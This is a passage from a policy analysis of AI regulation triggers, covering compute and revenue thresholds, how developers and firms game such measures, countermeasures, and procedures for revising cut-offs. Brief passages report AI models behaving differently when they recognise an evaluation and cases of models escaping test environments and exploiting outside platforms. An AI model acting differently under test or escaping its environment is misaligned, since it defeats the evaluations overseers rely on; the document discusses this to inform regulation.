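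The extremal mechanism appears when a proxy reaches values outside the range people have studied. When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no known model had used that much compute, so the drafters had to assume that compute would keep tracking danger beyond the models they knew. That assumption could fail, for instance if a company trained an enormous model only on customer calls. Such a failure is harder to anticipate than random error because it may not show up in existing data.

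In the causal mechanism, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the risk. The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts a developer's spending on security and evaluation as well as on training. Suppose a developer that already meets the revenue condition has spent $990 million over 36 months, and officials persuade it to spend another $15 million on security. It crosses the $1 billion cut-off even though its models have become safer.

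The adversarial mechanism requires someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. A company with $900 million in revenue might split its business between two subsidiaries earning $450 million each. If the law counted them separately, neither would reach a $500 million cut-off. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism the closest to Campbell's law.

Only the adversarial mechanism involves gaming, and much of that is legal. A company that earns $900 million and reports $450 million is lying, but one that reorganises itself may be within the law, and one that decides not to grow has done nothing wrong. The other three mechanisms can arise without intent, but a developer can still exploit them. If a developer submitted only the lowest of ten results from the hacking test above, that score would on average be almost eight points below the model's real skill, so a law should require developers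 to submit every result.

### French firms, American banks and Volkswagen

Companies in France take on extra duties at 50 employees, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, forming a health and safety committee, and sharing profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers.

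The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the French data had a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52. Garicano and colleagues used the shape of the bulge and dip, and the shortage of firms at every larger size, to estimate that the duties imposed a cost equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

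*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) then recalculated each firm's size from its payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many of the firms had reported too few employees. The share of firms that under-reported jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms were most likely to leave out one employee if they had 50, two if they had 51, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

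Firms could under-report their headcount on tax returns with little risk, because the figure did not affect the tax and an error in it carried no tax penalty. Errors in payroll declarations, by contrast, could bring heavy fines. But trade unions and employees could usually see only the figure on the tax return, so in practice it decided whether the duties applied. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent once that figure passed 49.

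Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and got similar estimates of the cost, because these depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms and much less on the spike. So it is still unclear how many firms really stayed small. The misreporting is much clearer, and researchers could detect it because they had thousands of firms to compare and a second record that employers had good reason to fill in correctly.

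The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, limits the fee that a bank with more than $10 billion in assets can collect when a customer pays by debit card. The limit cut the average fee from about 44 cents to about 24, so a bank that handles 100 million such payments a year would lose about $20 million a year. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compared banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion with other banks, before and after the law, and found slower growth just below the thresholds.

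A bank that slows its growth actually stays smaller, whereas a French firm that leaves an employee off a form only appears smaller. Researchers could detect the slower growth because banks had already been publishing quarterly balance sheets for years before the law. Researchers can also use the quarterly figures to spot a bank that shrinks briefly at the end of December, when the card-fee rule measures its assets, and grows again by March.

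Volkswagen gamed American laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides with software in its diesel cars. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emission controls fully on, so the cars passed. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another five to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within it. Californian regulators followed up with their own tests. In September 2015, after the authorities refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted using software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. The researchers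 found the discrepancy, which repeating the laboratory test would have missed, because they measured the cars in conditions the software did not recognise as a test.

### Where the AI measures are exposed

Compute is most like the French headcount, because the developer does its own count and outsiders rarely see another record. Suppose a main training run takes 8.5 × 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning takes 1.0 × 10^25 and generating private training text takes 0.8 × 10^25. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, or 9.5 × 10^25 without the generated text. California's SB 53 does not mention such text, so a developer that left it out might not be making a false statement. The simplest defence is a complete list of what counts, like the EU's. The regulator also needs a second record, such as bills for chip rental or logs from a data centre.

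Test questions and answers can end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and raise a model's score. A higher score helps a developer advertise its model, but not stay below a capability cut-off. Contaminated data is therefore more likely to make a harmless model meet such a trigger than to help a dangerous one avoid it. The incentive is reversed for tests that a model must pass, for example by refusing to help with an attack, because the developer gains if its model has memorised the right responses. For a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is a developer that makes little effort to find out what its model can do.

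Splitting revenue between affiliates is the easiest of these problems to anticipate, and the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act already count affiliates together. The FRONTIER Act also uses a rolling 36-month total, so a company gains little by lowering its figure at the end of one year. A test that counts only AI revenue is easier to game, because the company decides how much of a mixed product's price to attribute to AI.

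Models can also act differently when they recognise a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says its models increasingly do so, although the six it studied respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use.

### Does avoiding the threshold make a model safer?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it gets a less capable, and so less dangerous, model. A company could lower its score on a particular benchmark without changing much else, but it "cannot simply decide to use less compute" and keep the same capabilities. If they are right, a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the law still reduces the risk, which is roughly the law's purpose.

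They make this claim for a fixed model design and training method, and even then it is much stronger for large cuts in compute than for small ones. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting compute tenfold raises loss by about 12 per cent. That is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's similar measure, so a tenfold cut would be a serious sacrifice. But a developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations need only cut to 9.9 × 10^25 to stay below a threshold of 10^26. By the same formula, that would raise its loss by about 1 per cent, so it would escape the duties while giving up almost no capability.

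Developers can change their methods too. If efficiency improves threefold a year, close to the central historical estimate, about nine weeks of progress would make up for that cut. A company can also choose a method that uses less compute from the start, such as training on the outputs of a stronger model.

Heim and Koessler recognise that efficiency gains are a challenge for compute thresholds, but they regard them as natural progress, not circumvention. This is a reasonable description of motive, since developers would try to save money on chips even if no law mentioned compute. Motive also matters for punishment, because nobody should fine a company for finding a better algorithm. But an equally dangerous model below the threshold escapes the duties whatever its developer's motive. Their claim that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent still holds for a developer that would have to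 cut its compute tenfold with its current methods, but not for one that is close to the threshold or has a method available that needs less compute.

### Can anyone show clustering below 10^26?

Public data can't currently show whether developers are keeping their models just below 10^26 operations, partly because there are so few models. CSIS's figures for May 2026 put around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. If nobody were avoiding the threshold and these models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one or two would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 by chance, and there would be about a one in 20 chance of finding four or more there. A researcher would therefore need to find at least four before suspecting avoidance.

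The researcher also couldn't tell which models belong in that range. Outside estimates for closed models can span a factor of three, and an error that large would hide any spike. The French data, by contrast, showed differences of a single employee. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models doesn't help, because it didn't include totals for individual models, and the better algorithms he credited would put models below the threshold even if no one were trying to avoid it.

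The European Commission is better placed to look for clustering. The reports it receives on models above 10^25 operations are precise enough to show whether an unusual number of them stop at 9.8 or 9.9 × 10^25. They would not show clustering below the EU's own threshold, because a developer that stays below 10^25 normally does not have to report. To tell whether companies behind a spike had trained smaller models or undercounted operations, the Commission would have to compare the reports with records of chip use, much as Askenazy and colleagues compared tax returns with payrolls.

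### Countermeasures and their limits

A law can count compute across affiliates and successive runs. If a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and two affiliates each continue training it in turn with the same amount, the final model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The rule should follow the model's parameters from company to company, since adding up all of a group's training would combine unrelated models. It would still miss abilities that pass from one model to another through text, and separate models that are dangerous only when they work together.

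Secret test questions keep memorised answers from raising a score. If a model scores 90 per cent on the public questions and 60 per cent on secret ones of equal difficulty, the public score is probably inflated. But questions leak, so somebody has to keep writing new ones, and secrecy makes a result harder for the developer to challenge. Secret questions also do little to stop a company that wants a low score from getting one by not trying to bring out its model's abilities. A regulator can address that by letting an independent team prepare the model for the test.

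Outside auditors can examine records that the public never sees, but they depend on the companies they audit for future work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In November, the state's expert panel recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough, and consider assigning the evaluations itself. Assigning evaluations would remove much of the pressure to please a client, but it would not increase the small number of people who can do this work, and an auditor could still miss a training run if the developer withheld the logs.

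Employees may know about such a run. The same panel wants California to extend its protection for AI whistle-blowers to contractors and former employees, which makes sense because contractors may operate a company's data centres. But an engineer who sees only one team's logs may not know the total for the model. If the company has avoided the threshold legally, there may also be no violation to report.

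Penalties for false statements can make lying a bad bargain. If a company saves an amount g by lying, and has a probability q of being caught and fined F, the fine outweighs the saving when

q × F > g.

Suppose a false report saves a company €2 million. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, which is enough to deter the lie if the chance of detection is above about 13 per cent. If the lie saves €120 million, a company with €8 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €240 million, so the chance of detection would have to be above 50 per cent. Large fines therefore cannot replace inspections. They also work badly where the counting rules are vague, because they frighten honest developers while a dishonest one can claim to have misunderstood. In France, employers faced heavy fines for false payroll records but none for misreporting their headcount on the tax return, and they misreported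 the headcount.

A regulator can also collect several measures that are hard to change together. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations, but its bills show 100 million hours on H100 chips. At the chips' 16-bit peak speed, those hours would allow about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so the reported figure is only 25 per cent of the peak. DeepSeek reached about 35 per cent with similar chips. The difference doesn't prove that the report is false, since the chips may also have run experiments, but an auditor could ask the developer to explain it.

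The extra measures work better as checks on the main one than as further conditions joined with "and", because a developer could avoid obligations that require all the conditions by lowering any one measure. The measures should also be of different kinds, and at least one has to test what the model can do, because more efficient training reduces operations, chip bills and electricity use together.

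## Decide who may revise the trigger, and how

A fixed cut-off goes out of date even if every developer reports honestly. Growing budgets push more models above it each year, while better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it. Legislators can leave it for a future legislature to change, give an agency the power to change it, or write a formula that adjusts it automatically.

### Why raising the number is only half a cure

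Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold each year, and the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls by two-thirds each year. In the first year, the largest run takes 10^27 operations, the capability needs 10^26, and the law's cut-off is also 10^26. Developers release ten models a year in each tenfold range of compute. The law therefore covers ten models in the first year, all of them dangerous, and misses no dangerous ones.

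Two years later, the largest run takes 1.6 × 10^28 operations and the capability needs only 1.1 × 10^25. The number of dangerous models released that year is

10 × log₁₀(1.6 × 10^28 / 1.1 × 10^25) ≈ 32.

| What the regulator does | Cut-off after two years | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cut-off alone | 10^26 | 22 | 10 |
| Raises it as fast as budgets grow | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10 | 22 |
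| Lowers it as fast as algorithms improve | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off brings the workload back to ten models, but the law then misses more than twice as many dangerous models as it would have if the cut-off had stayed the same. The gap between the cut-off and the dangerous level of compute grows threefold a year if the regulator does nothing, and twelvefold a year if it raises the cut-off in line with budgets.

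The example assumes that every developer has the latest methods, so it exaggerates how quickly the misses build up. It also treats every covered model as dangerous, though many of the extra models might be harmless. But a longer list of covered models isn't evidence that the extra ones are harmless. A better reason to raise the threshold would be that models trained with a given amount of compute had become less dangerous, for instance because software companies had fixed the flaws that such models can find.

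Kumar and Manning expect fixed cut-offs to catch more new models each year than the year before. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* generally approves of SB 53 but raises the opposite concern, that its threshold will miss equally powerful models that take less compute. It says algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 53 months, or in about 25 months if efficiency tripled every year. Legislators therefore can't choose a safe date for the next revision when they pass the law.

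### Four routes to a new number

| Route | Who decides | What they can change | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold, and additional benchmarks and indicators | Months |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Any part of the definitions | About a year |
| California's vetoed SB 1047 | A state agency, with a board's approval | Two compute thresholds | Yearly |
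| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress, after a proposal from the Energy Secretary | The definition of a covered system | As slow as a new law |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative procedure. It consults national experts and adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

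The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. 2026 accounts of the act, such as Digital Magazin's, still give it as 10^25, so the Commission seems not to have changed it by December, although it may be preparing to. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has defended the act's ability to keep up with developments, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

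This route is fairly quick and leaves elected politicians a veto. But companies need to lobby only a few officials, and Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject the Commission's number.

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. SB 53 took almost nine months to go from introduction to the governor's signature, and another three to take effect. On the same timetable, a recommendation made in January 2027 would change the law in January 2028. If efficiency tripled in the meantime, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be three times too high when it took effect.

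The department's preparation adds to the delay. The California Department of Technology said on its web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, that it would consider only comments submitted through its form before 1 June 2026. That deadline fell before the attack on Hugging Face in July and McCandlish's December statement about Claude's training compute, so outsiders could not comment on either through the form. The department can still consider such events, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed, so the department's view of the 10^26 threshold was still unknown then.

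The process is slow but relatively open. The department may publish all comments with the names of those who sent them, and legislators have to vote on any change. Lobbying to keep the current threshold is still easy, because a company that likes it only has to stop a bill from passing.

**SB 1047**, which was vetoed, would have had California's Government Operations Agency reset the compute thresholds every year, starting by January 2027 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A nine-member board, including experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity and one member from the AI industry, would have had to approve each change. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But the politicians who appointed them could have removed them at will, so a company could still have tried to influence the board through those politicians.

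The agency's power would have been limited by a cost condition it could not change. To be covered, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so only models above about 1.4 × 10^26 would have met the condition, and lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have covered no additional models. Even if cloud prices were four times as high as they assumed, the condition would have excluded every model below about 3.6 × 10^25. It would have excluded larger models over time as computing got cheaper and the bill raised the $100 million figure with inflation.

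A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A joint resolution must pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a law.

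There is a good argument for this, because developers that released a covered model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day, and it is reasonable for elected legislators to decide who faces that risk. But the testing programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. If efficiency improved threefold every year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 4.6 × 10^22 by the end. Opponents of a lower threshold could block any change by delaying the resolution in one house.

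Under all four, the old threshold stays in force if nobody acts. As long as better algorithms are the main cause of drift, this helps developers whose capable models are below the threshold. If growing budgets become the main cause, delay will instead hurt developers whose harmless models are above it. An official who decides alone, as the NSA director does in the voluntary federal programme, can act faster than any of these bodies. But when the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it has changed.

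### What happened to the Attorney General's power

SB 53 originally allowed the definition of a "large developer" to be revised faster. Under the July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the state's Attorney General could use regulations to change the definition by January 2027 and every year after that. By September, legislators had replaced this power with the Department of Technology's review.

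The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives only one reason for this change, "to address opposition concerns", and it gives that reason for a whole list of changes to the bill. It doesn't explain what opponents disliked about this one. They may have objected that the Attorney General would choose which companies to regulate, receive their incident reports and also sue them for penalties. Companies may also have preferred to leave the decision to a legislature they could lobby, rather than to an official who could act without a vote.

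The Attorney General's regulations could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller companies, or companies far behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The regulations could therefore have covered an efficient model from a company like Anthropic, but not a start-up's copy of it a year later.

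SB 1047's agency could change only the compute figures. The Department of Technology can recommend changes but not make them, though the committee expected that its recommendations could include criteria based on capability as well as new numbers. This broader scope follows the 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which advised lawmakers to provide a way to change the metrics themselves.

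The two California bills also give the reviser different goals. SB 1047 directed the agency to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A department that follows this instruction could recommend dropping last year's models from the definition while they are still dangerous. SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, state that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require more legislation.

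A regulator can also change who is covered without changing the threshold, by changing what counts toward it. Lawfare argues that California may need to include a teacher model's compute when assessing a distilled model, even though tracing the teacher may be difficult. A student trained with 10^25 operations would then exceed California's threshold if its teacher took 1.2 × 10^26. Such a change can matter as much as a tenfold cut in the threshold, so it should go through the same public procedure.

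A sensible division of labour would let an agency move the number within limits set by statute, such as 10^25 and 10^26, and leave a change of metric to the legislature. The agency would publish its evidence, and the legislature would have 90 days to object. When the agency lowers the number, it should allow for the time until the next revision. If a capability needs 10^26 operations now, the change takes six months and the next one will take effect a year later, then at threefold yearly progress the new cut-off should be

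10^26 / 3^1.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25.

### Cut-offs that move by themselves

A law could avoid most of these decisions by defining the cut-off relative to the largest known training run. One version covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a cut-off would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily under this cut-off than under a fixed one that covers more models every year.

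Suppose the largest known training run took 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the cut-off at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. A start-up has a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The law covers it because its training took 8 × 10^25 operations. The next year, another company trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations. The cut-off rises to 2 × 10^26 and the start-up's model becomes exempt, although it can still break into the same systems. A large company could also exempt its own older models by training a bigger one.

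The law could keep a model covered until an evaluation clears it. That would solve the problem for the start-up's existing model, but not for a new one that another company trains with the same compute and abilities. Relative cut-offs have this weakness because they rise automatically as budgets grow. In the earlier example, that policy missed 22 of 32 dangerous models.

They also make one company's duties depend on information that another company keeps secret. Outside estimates of a closed model's compute can range from 4.1 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. If that model were the largest, the cut-off could be between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, and a developer with a model at 8 × 10^24 could not tell whether the law covered it. A regulator with access to training records could publish a rounded figure every January without naming the company. Developers would then know the current cut-off, but not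 the one that would apply when they finished a long project. The regulator might also lack access to the records of a foreign company with a larger model.

A cut-off could instead fall on a fixed schedule to keep up with better algorithms. If it started at 10^26 operations and fell threefold a year, it would reach 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. A start-up running 64 H100 chips at peak speed could pass that in under eight months. If efficiency had improved only 1.7-fold a year, the capability that first took 10^26 operations would still take about 1.2 × 10^25, and the cut-off would be ten times too low. Automatic adjustment works well for inflation or population because governments publish reliable figures for them, but algorithmic efficiency has no comparable official figure.

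### Signs that the trigger needs revising

A regulator should watch for evidence that the trigger is failing, and collect the data that would reveal it.

| Sign | Data to collect | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A model below the cut-off causes serious harm or nearly does | Incident reports from all developers, with the model's training compute and type | Lower the cut-off, or add one for that type of model |
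| Leading models reach the top of a test | Every model's scores on each task, with the date and test settings | Introduce a harder test |
| Many covered models show no dangerous capability | Independent evaluation results for each covered model, with its compute | Lighten the duties or raise the cut-off |

California does not yet collect the information it needs to notice the first sign. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it need not ask for training compute. If California receives reports mainly about models above the threshold, it may conclude that the threshold is in the right place.

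*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the state knew the training compute in each case, it could count how many of the models would have been covered at a threshold of 10^26 and how many at 10^25. Some of this information may come out in court, since CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

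The European Commission can ask developers directly for information about their models. In late August it sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and in October it was reviewing their answers, according to Arab 48. Its scientific panel of 60 experts could help interpret them. Similar requests to developers of models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would show whether the threshold is missing capable models.

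When a test is saturated, the regulator needs to translate the old cut-off into a score on a harder test. It can do this by giving both tests to the same models, including some older ones that scored close to the old cut-off. If the old cut-off was 60 per cent, and models that scored around 60 per cent on the old test score around 15 per cent on the new one, 15 per cent is a reasonable place to start. The regulator should therefore arrange to keep access to older models, which developers often withdraw.

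A lack of findings is the hardest sign to interpret. If a share p of the models just above the cut-off were dangerous, the chance that accurate evaluations of n such models would find nothing is

(1 − p)^n.

With the invented costs used earlier, a licence was worth imposing only if more than 20 per cent of models would cause severe harm, and a testing duty only if more than 2 per cent would. If the share were 20 per cent, the chance of finding no harmful model would fall below 5 per cent after 14 evaluations, so 14 clean results would be a good reason to stop requiring a licence at that level of compute. Ending the tests would take 149 clean results, about five times the roughly 30 public models above 10^25 that Kumar and Manning cite for April 2025. Several versions of one company's model also count for less than the same number of unrelated models, because they are likely to have similar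 abilities.

None of these signs should change the threshold automatically, because an incident may have a cause that a new threshold would not fix, such as a narrow definition of what developers must report. But the law could require the regulator to respond to any of them within 60 days, either by proposing a revision or by publishing its reasons for keeping the trigger unchanged.
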